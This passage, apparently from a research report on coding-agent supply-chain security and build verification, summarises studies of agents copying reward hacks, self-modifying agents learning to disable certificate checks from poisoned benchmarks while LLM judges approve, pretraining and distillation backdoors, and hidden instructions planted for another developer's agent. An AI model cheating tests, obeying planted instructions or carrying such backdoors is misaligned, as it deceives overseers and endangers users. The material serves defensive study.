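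The altered copies came from a compromised cache between the user and Open VSX, the registry that feeds Cursor's marketplace. Anthropic did not make them, and Open VSX never carried them. The cache comes after every check Anthropic could have run on its source, reviewers and build. As with XcodeGhost, reviewing the extension's genuine source code would not have revealed the alteration.

The credential limited what the attacker could do. The attacker used access to the cache to alter one extension for some of the Cursor editor's users. Cursor reports that the attacker obtained no release signing keys and never reached the separate system from which it ships the editor. With the keys and access to that system, the attacker might have been able to alter the editor itself for all users.

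The agents in this case did not misbehave, but their traces contributed to the incident because a trace preserves whatever the agent saw, including passwords. The session logs of W and B therefore belong in the library's reliance graph, and so does any supplier that stores them. The graph's arrows also continue beyond the 5,000 users, because the altered program was part of a coding agent's harness and ran on machines where people and agents write software for others. Cursor says the incident did not affect customers' code repositories, and neither of its accounts describes further tampering. But a harness, like a compiler, is a valuable target because whoever controls it can influence everything made with it.

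### Instruction and memory files

Every agent that works in a repository reads the repository's rules file. If 40 contributors each start five agent sessions a day, a line in that file goes into 200 sessions daily. Few people reread the file once it works, and a change to it does not look like a change to the software.

Suppose W, while compromised, adds a sentence to the library's rules file stating that another layer already compares host names and that nobody should repeat the check. The operator then discovers the compromise and replaces W with a clean agent. The new W reads the file and leaves out the comparison. R reads the same file and approves the code. Neither agent is compromised, but R fails to stop the flaw because it relies on the same false information as the new W.

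Some project files can trigger commands directly, as well as advise an agent. According to Rapid7, a security company, a settings file in the project folder could make versions of Cursor before 3.0 run commands without the user's approval, even if an agent had created the file. An agent could therefore leave behind an instruction in one session that the editor would carry out later, whether or not the model would have followed it. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

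In the AISI incident, agents used written messages to influence other agents, with mixed results. The agent behind the malicious pull request also posted a report on another project by a developer it was targeting, with hidden instructions meant for that developer's Claude Code agent. Demir found this too, and there is no sign that it worked. But an agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind. AISI reports that later agents found and used them.

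Those agents were in separate runs, and nobody had designed a channel between them, but they could reach each other through the open internet. The runs were therefore not all independent, which is another reason not to treat 10 runs out of 122 as a rate. A diagram of a pipeline's intended connections can also be incomplete, because two agents that can write to and read from the same public place may be connected even if the diagram shows no link between them.

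A planted instruction lasts only as long as some agent reads the file containing it. A separate and harder question is whether an agent can pass a flaw to its successors through their training or harness, so that the flaw survives after everyone has deleted the file.

### Conduct that other agents copy

Agents can also pick up a practice from one another's work without being told to. The best evidence concerns reward hacking, or earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting some agents once for each round they worked.

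Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the test as faulty. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

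Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat there, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In further experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and changed one feature at a time. The word "accepted" had a large effect. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

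Rejection gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated as well. The record still showed them how to pass. Agents can learn in the same way from a pull request that R rejects if it stays where they read it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

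That comparison probably overstates the effect of copying. Agents may be more likely to cheat on some problems than on others, and on those problems an agent would be more likely both to have cheating neighbours and to cheat itself. Agents also cheated more after watching honest teammates fail. Of those that saw six failures, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. The experiments with planted records are firmer evidence because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

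Warnings helped most when they came early. In the networks, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. In the library's pipeline, an objection should help more before the merge than after it.

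The cheating did not spread far on its own. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and stayed in the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents whose record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. The models' weights never changed, so the behaviour depended on what was in each agent's context.

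The results also depended on the model. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for every Claude model or setting, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

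Vaid's agents were reward hacking, not committing sabotage. They cheated to pass a test that they could not pass honestly, and the copied code solved a problem that the copier also had. A backdoor solves no such problem for the next agent, so the 94% is not an estimate of how readily backdoors would spread. The experiments do show that an agent can follow the example of accepted work over a written rule, and that it may copy a bad method even after a reviewer has correctly rejected it. Both can happen without the first agent intending harm.

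The two overlap in some code. Suppose the library's test server has a certificate with the wrong name, so a correct library fails the test. W makes the test pass by skipping the name check for that server, and the maintainer merges the change. Another agent, stuck on a similar failure, finds the exception in the accepted code and adds one for the server that delivers updates. Neither agent intended sabotage, but someone impersonating that server can now send the library's users a false update.

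## Can a coding agent pass a planted flaw on to its successors?

A coding agent may pass a flaw to its next version through harness code it helped write, or through its outputs if a developer trains the new model on them. Deleting a bad rules file does not remove a flaw passed on in either way. Thompson's compiler infected its successors when it compiled them. Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether coding agents that rewrite themselves can do something similar in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*.

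### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A self-modifying agent works in a loop. It attempts a benchmark, a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring. A model then reads the record of those attempts and proposes a change to the harness, and the agent carries it out. The new version then attempts the benchmark, and the loop mostly continues from the versions that scored best. In the systems Roesner and Kohno studied, the weights never change, so the agent's gains are all new tools or standing instructions in the harness.

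The agent starts out clean, and the attacker cannot alter it, its harness or its model. The attacker controls only the benchmark, and might publish a new one for others to use or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one. The aim is to produce an agent that writes insecure code on ordinary tasks long after the benchmark is gone.

Roesner and Kohno tried passing on a planted flaw in three research systems whose code is public. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes tools for itself and keeps a family tree of its versions. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits the written instructions given to its coder. Three language-model judges, each with a different prompt, review every change it proposes. Hyperagents has one agent that does the tasks and another that edits the first one's instructions and can also edit its own. Roesner and Kohno know of no production software written by any of the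 three systems.

### A benchmark that rewards switching off a check

The planted flaw involved the same certificate checks that the download library depends on. Each of five tasks was to write a function that fetches data over HTTPS. The test servers used self-signed certificates, which no certificate authority vouches for. A correct program could not connect and failed the test, so the only way to pass was to switch the checks off.

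Programmers sometimes turn off certificate checks for internal test servers, and the scoring didn't mention security, so the benchmark looked careless at worst. A clean version of the benchmark had the same tasks but used trusted certificates.

Each evolved agent then solved ten new tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public addresses with valid certificates, and none required switching off certificate checks.

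| System | Model | Unsafe solutions after the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with an altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | not tested |
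| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

The agents had learned far too broad a lesson. In the SICA run with Sonnet 4.5, the coder's new instruction was to provide a way to disable the checks "when needed", but the coder disabled them every time. As with the missing name comparison, the resulting programs still worked with honest servers.

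The new tasks so far resembled the benchmark, so Roesner and Kohno also tried five in which the connection was incidental, such as installing a package, checking for an update or looking up a city's coordinates. The seven contaminated agents wrote unsafe code in 101 of 105 solutions when the task description said "over HTTPS", and in 92 of 105 when the only hint was the address itself. The original agents wrote none in either case. Most programs use the download library to check for updates, so a writing agent W with this history would probably put the flaw into the library.

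Two further flaws transferred less completely. The first was skipping the signature check on tokens that tell a server who a user is. A server that skips this check will accept forged tokens, and agents learned to skip it from a benchmark that supplied the wrong keys. On new tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine skipped the check in 43 of 48 solutions, SICA in 15 and Hyperagents in 35. The second flaw was reading configuration files in a way that lets a malicious file run commands. The Darwin Gödel Machine used this method in all 30 solutions, while the other two systems sometimes chose a less dangerous one that was still riskier than the tasks required.

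### What the attacker needs

The attack works only if five steps all succeed. The agent must write the flaw while attempting the benchmark, a model must propose building it into the harness, the agent must build it in, the new version must score well enough to survive, and later versions must use what they inherited. One of the two gpt-oss-120b runs produced a tool that switched off the checks by default, but the agent never used it.

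Running more generations makes the middle steps of the attack more likely to succeed. In preliminary trials on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5, 10 of 40 proposals contained the certificate flaw, and the agent built it into the tool in 22 of 24 attempts. These rates imply a chance of about 0.25 × 0.92 = 0.23 that a generation produces an unsafe tool. If the rate stayed the same and generations were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe tool in 12 generations would be 1 − 0.77¹², or about 96%. Once the agent uses such a tool, its benchmark score rises, which favours keeping the tool.

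The attack on the Darwin Gödel Machine worked only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote one of the system's internal prompts, which the attacker in their threat model could not have done. The original prompt told the system to look for general improvements and avoid fixes specific to one task. The system's designers included this instruction to prevent overfitting to benchmarks, but it also happened to block the attack. SICA and Hyperagents had no such instruction, and the attack worked on them without any alteration to either system.

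Roesner and Kohno mostly failed to teach agents to write record-keeping code with an explicit backdoor that would return every record when a request contained a certain keyword. Even when the tests required the backdoor, only one run produced an agent that added it on new tasks, and that agent did so in 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents identified the missing keyword as the reason for their low scores but did not turn it into a general rule.

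Code that switches off certificate checks is short, familiar and can have an innocent use, whereas the backdoor was an odd local convention. The method therefore seems better suited to spreading bad coding practices that models have already learned than to introducing flaws that an attacker has designed.

These results come from one or two runs per condition, and every benchmark task pushed towards the flaw. It is unclear whether a few poisoned tasks among hundreds of clean ones would be enough. The models are also old by December 2026 standards. Sonnet 4.5, among the strongest available in late 2025, avoided the flaw in the Darwin Gödel Machine but adopted it in the other two systems, so using a stronger model does not guarantee that the flaw will be avoided. The harness also appears to matter, although the experiments did not isolate its effect.

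### What the reviewers did

SICA's three judges approved the unsafe instructions. In the Qwen3.5 runs, all three endorsed making the change "universal and unconditional" to raise the score, and their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed going back to a conditional version. The judges asked only for simpler guidance, and the unconditional instruction was still there at the end of the run.

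Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth judge, also running on Qwen3.5, and told it to veto anything that raised a security issue. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail there. Half of the solutions to the new tasks were then unsafe. In the next generation it objected, and required the agent to keep the rule of trying first with the checks and then, if that failed, without them.

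All the later solutions were safe, but a program that followed the rule literally would not be. An impostor's certificate would make the first connection attempt fail, and the program would then connect without checking the certificate.

The judges saw the same scores as the agent and weighted them similarly. If the reviewing agent R learns that a change to W makes more tests pass, it may accept the change for the same reason W proposed it. Roesner and Kohno suggest that the harness could enforce a security veto mechanically, so that a better score cannot override it.

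### Whether the flaw survives further training on clean tasks

Roesner and Kohno tested whether contamination fades by letting one contaminated agent from each system keep evolving for several generations on a different benchmark. The table shows how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks were unsafe at the end.

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
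| The poisoned one again, for comparison | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean twin | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One built to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean twin neither rewarded nor penalised switching off the checks, so the agents had no pressure to drop the habit. The habit's survival on the general security benchmark is more surprising, because Roesner and Kohno had added a certificate-checking task to that benchmark. But the task never mentioned HTTPS and supplied the address only when the program ran. Little in it triggered the habit, so the agent passed about half the time without losing it.

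Only the purpose-built benchmark worked, and writing it required knowing what the flaw was and which words triggered it. Even with that benchmark, the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and used it in 8 of 30 solutions. SICA made its instruction conditional, and Hyperagents deleted its instruction.

### How close this comes to Thompson's attack

Thompson's attack needed a trigger, a payload, persistence and a tool that processes its own next version. A self-modifying agent meets the last condition as fully as a compiler does.

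The trigger is looser than Thompson's, which matched exact lines of text. The contaminated agents responded to the subject of a task, so they recognised jobs that the attacker had never described. They were also less predictable. In the signed-token tasks, the tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote for itself skipped the check when a task used words like "read" and kept it when a task used words like "verify". But a contaminated version of Hyperagents switched off the certificate checks even in a function named `secure_fetch`.

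The attacker's biggest disadvantage is that the payload is visible. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the contaminated agents put the flaw in source code, where R, a human reviewer or an ordinary scanning program can see it. Connecting to a server with a bad certificate would also expose it. The cause is just as readable, because it is an English instruction or a short tool in the harness, but somebody still has to read it and recognise the danger. One of SICA's instructions, for example, was about handling self-signed certificates on local test servers, which sounds like sensible advice.

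Another difference is that Thompson's compiler reinserted the attack at every rebuild, whereas the agents' flaw lasted because each version began as an edited copy of the previous one and the agent had no reason to remove it. Restoring the original harness would remove the flaw, provided nobody used the poisoned benchmark again. None of the experiments had a contaminated agent write a new harness from scratch, which would be a closer parallel to recompiling clean source.

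Some agents copy more actively. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies coding agents that save reusable skills in a library and consult it on later tasks. If someone plants a malicious skill there, the agent may copy its contents into new skills that it writes, which it later treats like any others. If each copy leads on average to *m* new ones, the expected number after *t* rounds is *m*ᵗ, so the copying dies out when *m* is below one and can continue when *m* is above one. The copying sustained itself with Google's Gemma 4 model but died out with another model, because the outcome depends on how readily a model copies and on whether the copies keep matching later tasks. Deleting the planted skill would not be enough in such a system, because the agent's own copies would remain.

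### Poisoned training data

Replacing the harness does not change the model's weights, and nobody can search weights for a bad instruction. An attacker can influence the weights through pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text taken largely from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into the pretraining data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model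 produced gibberish after the phrase.

It took 250 documents at every model size, and 100 were not enough. For the largest model, those documents came to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) out of 260 billion. A 0.1% share would have been 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

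Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining data to a working agent. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, pretrained models of three sizes on it, and then trained each model on only clean data to carry out tasks by typing commands. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's address whenever it encountered a file path containing a particular company's name. An attacker would not need to plant this trigger, because it would already be on the company's machines. If the build service B ran on such a model, the name of the project folder might be enough to activate the backdoor.

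The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger. The two smaller models did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. No poisoned model issued the command on a set of ordinary prompts without the trigger. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

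The most effective documents stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software change, rather than showing an agent obeying the trigger. Fake transcripts of an agent at work achieved only 3.2% with the same trigger and model.

This attack needed far more text than the one by Souly and colleagues, since a share of 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, a string of rare characters, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% at the full amount. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor estimate of how many it would take to corrupt a coding agent. The command was also always the same, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoning can teach a model to write subtle flaws suited to each project, as W would have to do to leave out the name comparison.

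### Traits hidden in a model's output

A developer may also train a new model (the student) on the output of an older one (the teacher), a practice called distillation. The obvious precaution is to remove anything harmful from the teacher's output before training.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that this may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. A teacher model instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers. Cloud's team discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. Cloud's team called this effect subliminal learning.

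The trait passed from teacher to student when both started from the same base model, but not, for example, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. A likely explanation is that training a student to copy its teacher, even on numbers, pulls its weights towards the teacher's. If the two began as the same model, this also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits.

An agent's habits can be passed on in the same way. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for safe tasks, and discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. On new tasks where deleting was one option among several, a student model trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

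Part of that gap came from the teacher's terse style, which led students to act without looking first. A comparison student that learned the same style from a harmless teacher reached 6.9%. When the researchers let the agents investigate and executed the actions they chose, 33.9% of the student's sessions ended with something permanently destroyed, against 11.2% for the comparison student and 6.4% for the original model.

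A second model checked the remaining plans for destructive intent and removed one of 1,200, and the habit was still passed on. Results ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repeats of the first test.

Dang and colleagues could not pass on a habit that depended on a trigger, perhaps because their teacher had learned it weakly. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) succeeded in *Beyond Owls*. Their teacher answered in French if a prompt contained a female name, and they trained students on number sequences it generated. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. These students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. A student that saw only the numbers needed 50 times as many sequences and ended up answering in French on 8.5% of prompts with female names. In another experiment, students of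 a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning is a reliable channel. They found it only with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in its training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, not far above the 8.9% for a model without that training.

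That makes subliminal learning less likely to be a common accident, but an attacker can design data to cause it. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the effect into an attack that works between different models. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

The student does not need to see the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student was trained only on its own answers and a judge model's scores for them. In some settings, it picked up the judge's hidden trait. If W's developer used R's verdicts as training scores, R could influence the next W without writing any code.

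How long a trait lasts matters as much as whether it passes on once. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave three teacher models a preference for owls and followed each one's influence through ten generations of students. Every student started from the same base model and trained only on numbers produced by the generation before it. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Two of the three teachers were chosen because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so the preference might fade faster in a typical chain.

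When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but the models' internal activity still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question. The researchers then added a tenth-generation student's shift to the untouched base model, again without a system prompt. At the highest strength tested, the base model mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers on average across the three chains. A test of behaviour alone would have found nothing wrong with these students. The internal measurement detected the shift, but Vo and colleagues built it from the original teachers, which an auditor looking for an unknown trait would not have.

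## What do reproducible builds and signed provenance prove?

Outsiders can check what happened to source code after an agent wrote it, though nobody can yet search a model's weights for planted behavior. Reproducible builds let them test whether a package came from the source its producer names. Signed provenance records who built the package, where, and from what. Both tools are older than coding agents, and neither was designed to show that the source itself is safe.

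### An exact definition

According to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate every specified artifact bit for bit. The source is usually one revision in a repository, or an archive of it. The environment includes the dependencies, their versions and any settings that affect the result. The authors or distributors decide which of these details matter and which files must match.

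A reproducible build protects users only once an independent party has reproduced it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Reproducible Build* therefore reserves the term "verified reproducible build" for builds that have been independently reproduced.

People normally compare builds by their hashes, so they don't need to exchange the files. A signature stored inside the package stops an outsider's hash from matching, because outsiders don't have the key to recreate the signature. Reproducible Builds' *Making plans* advises projects in this position to publish a script that removes the signature before the comparison.

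### Why honest builds differ

Two honest builds of the same source often produce different files for trivial reasons.

| Cause | How it changes the output | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | A tool writes the current time into the file | Give every tool the same fixed time |
| File order | Disks list the same folder in different orders, and archive tools keep the order they receive | Sort the names first |
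| Build paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in, such as `/home/alice/project` | Remove the path or replace it with a standard one |
| Parallelism | Tasks that run at the same time finish in a varying order | Sort the results before writing them |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler generates different code | Record the exact version and install it again |

Timestamps cause most failures to reproduce a build. For *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), Benedetti and colleagues built 4,000 packages from each of six collections under varying conditions. At first, only 2.1% of Maven (Java) packages and no RubyGems (Ruby) packages came out the same. When the researchers set `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which fixes the timestamp that build tools write, the figures rose to 92.6% for Maven and 97.1% for RubyGems.

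Sometimes the variation is deliberate. Some Rust programs include random bytes, chosen during the build, as a secret that makes one kind of attack harder. But as a developer pointed out in the April report from Reproducible Builds (2026), everyone who downloads the executable gets the same bytes, so they aren't secret.

### How rebuilders compare hashes

A rebuilder is a person or organization that repeats other people's builds and publishes the results. Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, has the most developed procedure:

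1. Debian's own machine builds a package and writes a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the exact version of every build dependency.
2. The rebuilder downloads the source and the `.buildinfo` file, and installs those same versions in an isolated environment.
3. The rebuilder runs the build and computes the hash of the result.
4. The rebuilder compares this hash with that of the package on Debian's download server.

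The last step is essential because two matching test builds don't verify the file that users install. Debian also runs a stress test that produces only such a pair, building each package twice under different conditions. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, counted five or six installations of the rebuilding software for Debian and asked for more, since users otherwise have to trust the one he helps to run.

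Users can make installation depend on rebuild results. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes repro-threshold, a demonstration that intercepts each Debian download and requests signed statements from several rebuilders. Repro-threshold allows the installation only if at least *m* of the *n* rebuilders obtained the same package, and applies the same rule to every dependency.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) introduces a system for the Nix package collection that pools such statements from volunteers. Each statement ties the hash of a build recipe to the hashes of its outputs, and the builder signs it. The signature identifies the builder but doesn't prove that a build took place, because a lazy or corrupt builder could copy the published hash and sign that.

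### Five rebuilders, one different hash

Suppose build service B publishes a new version of the download library, and five organizations rebuild it. Four get the published hash and the fifth gets a different one.

The fifth organization's machine may be faulty or compromised, or the mismatch may have a harmless cause. In May 2026, someone rebuilt Arch Linux's package of the search tool `grep` and got a different result from Arch's own rebuilder. According to the May report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the build fetched translations from a remote site, so its output depended on when it ran.

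B and the four may also share a fault, and the fifth may have the only clean copy, perhaps because it got its compiler from somewhere else. A four-to-one vote cannot rule this out.

To find the cause, the fifth organization should first repeat its build. If the difference remains, it can use diffoscope, a program that unpacks two files and shows where they differ. A different date in a text field is easy to explain, but a difference in the machine instructions that compare host names would be a reason to withdraw the release. The organizations could then exchange compilers and dependencies one at a time until the hash changes, which would identify the input responsible. Investigations of this kind can be difficult, according to the manual for GNU Mes, a tool for building compilers from scratch (GNU's *Reproducible Builds*).

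The four matching hashes still rule out tampering by B alone, because honest rebuilders would not have matched a tampered package. An attacker who controls B and wants users to accept a bad package must also corrupt *m* rebuilders, or something they all use. Blocking a good package requires corrupting *n* − *m* + 1 rebuilders. With five rebuilders and a threshold of four, an attacker needs four to get a bad package accepted and two to block a good one. With a threshold of three, either attack requires three.

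Suppose each of five rebuilders independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least three of them are compromised is then about 1 in 100,000. But if all five install the same compiler, and that compiler has a 1% chance of being subverted, the chance that all five are wrong is at least 1 in 100. Adding more rebuilders with the same compiler would not reduce that risk.

### How much software passes

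Debian adopted a reproducibility requirement for packages on May 9, 2026. Its release team announced that Debian would hold back new packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce and existing packages that stop being reproducible (Gevers, 2026). Maintainers can request exceptions, and packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now.

By Levsen's figures, 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs in forky, the next Debian release, matched their rebuilds that month. The figure was 95.6% for trixie, the stable release at the time, and 82.7% for trixie's security updates. The security collection is small, with only 15 failing source packages, but it contains the updates people install most urgently.

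IzzyOnDroid, a collection of Android apps, reached 66.7% reproducibility in June 2026. A report published the same month found that Nix had reached up to 93% in 2024. A build that was once reproducible can later become impossible to reproduce. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, another Android collection, had already confirmed as reproducible. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those still matched, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026).

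The figures are much lower for registries where programmers upload packages they built themselves, which is where a library like the one in the example would normally appear. Debian controls its build machines and can record what they did, but a registry such as npm, which serves JavaScript programmers, receives a finished file, and an outsider has to work out which revision and tools produced it.

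In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) call a package verifiable if an outsider can recover that information and then rebuild the package. They tried this automatically on 34,005 packages from four registries. For npm packages without provenance, they completed 50.9% of the rebuilds, and 52.9% of those matched under a lenient standard that ignores differences in documentation and metadata, so about 27% passed overall. All the npm packages in Benedetti and colleagues' study were reproducible, but those researchers already had the source and ran both builds themselves.

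Lenient comparison requires someone to write rules for which differences to ignore, and an attacker who knows the rules may be able to hide a change in what they skip. Without such rules, however, few rebuilds would match the published files in some registries. One study of Python packages in the July report found that only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds, and 19.1% of another's, were identical to the published files.

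### A compiler that every rebuilder shares

Rebuilders can get matching hashes because they all install the same compiler, the one listed in the `.buildinfo` file. If that compiler were subverted like Thompson's, it would put the same backdoor into every rebuild of clean source. Five rebuilders would then get matching hashes and wrongly accept the result as genuine.

One remedy is diverse double-compiling, which tests the compiler with an unrelated one. Another is a bootstrappable build, which starts from a seed small enough for a person to check every byte and builds everything else, including the compiler, from readable source.

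Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, credits the developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, with a seed of 357 bytes. In outline, the chain runs as follows:

1. The seed, called hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the matching bytes. Its own source is a commented list of such digits.
2. hex0 builds slightly more capable versions of itself, which build a simple assembler.
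3. The assembler builds a compiler for a small part of the C language.
4. That compiler builds GNU Mes, which combines an interpreter for the language Scheme with a C compiler written in Scheme.
5. Mes compiles TinyCC, a small but more complete C compiler.
6. TinyCC compiles an old version of GCC, the standard GNU compiler, which compiles newer versions until the chain reaches a modern one.

Here the first compiler comes from text that anyone can read, so no earlier compiler executable can pass on a backdoor as in Thompson's attack. The chain still needs a processor, an operating system and a program to run the steps, and an attacker could have subverted any of them. Such subversion is much less likely if people run the chain on unrelated machines and get the same GCC. The February report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes another route, which starts from the shell, the program that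 runs typed commands. Any standard shell can build pnut, a C compiler, so a suspicious user could repeat the build with several unrelated shells.

A bootstrapped compiler still faithfully compiles malicious source code. For this reason, *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2024) combines reproducible and bootstrappable builds with independent, exhaustive and periodic source audits. Exhaustive audits are hard for people to carry out when agents can write more than a thousand lines of code a minute.

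### Signed records of who built what

Rebuilding takes time and computing power, and many packages cannot be rebuilt. Checking provenance takes less work because the recipient reads a signed record of the build instead of rebuilding the package.

in-toto, an open framework for such records, gives them a common format. An in-toto attestation names a file and its hash, makes one or more claims about it, and carries a signature over the whole. In SLSA provenance, the claims cover the build platform, the source revision and other inputs. A project can also use in-toto to publish a list of required steps and of who may sign for each, so that a recipient can notice a skipped step or a file that changed between two steps.

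Sigstore lets developers sign software without guarding a private key for years. For example, a GitHub build job receives a token that identifies its repository and workflow (the script that runs the build). Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The job signs the package and discards the key, and a public log records the signature. An attacker therefore cannot steal the key later, and a maintainer who watches the log can spot signatures that should not exist.

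SLSA ranks builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the commands a build runs. If the agent in B works inside a level 3 build, it can still run bad commands, but it cannot sign a false account of which source the build used.

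A separate source track covers what happens before the build. Its first level requires version control, the second requires a lasting history with a record for each revision, and the third requires continuous enforcement of the project's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to each change, so approval by the reviewing agent R would not count.

Reproducible builds and signed provenance establish origin. Malka and Engelen describe signing as evidence of who built something and rebuilding as evidence of what they built. A level 3 platform will sign accurate provenance for malware if someone submits the malware's source code.

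Provenance also helps rebuilders only a little. Solarin and colleagues tried to verify packages that had provenance, both with and without using it. Using it raised the share that passed by at most 3.6 percentage points, and in RubyGems lowered it by 0.9 points. Packages with provenance did much better overall than those without, but mostly because their developers had more orderly build practices. Only 2.0–6.6% of packages in the four registries had provenance.

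Provenance can also be wrong when nobody has falsified it. A release script may start from one commit, change the version number, save that change as a second commit and publish from the second. Solarin and colleagues found that the provenance then names the first commit.

### A registry that trusted a name

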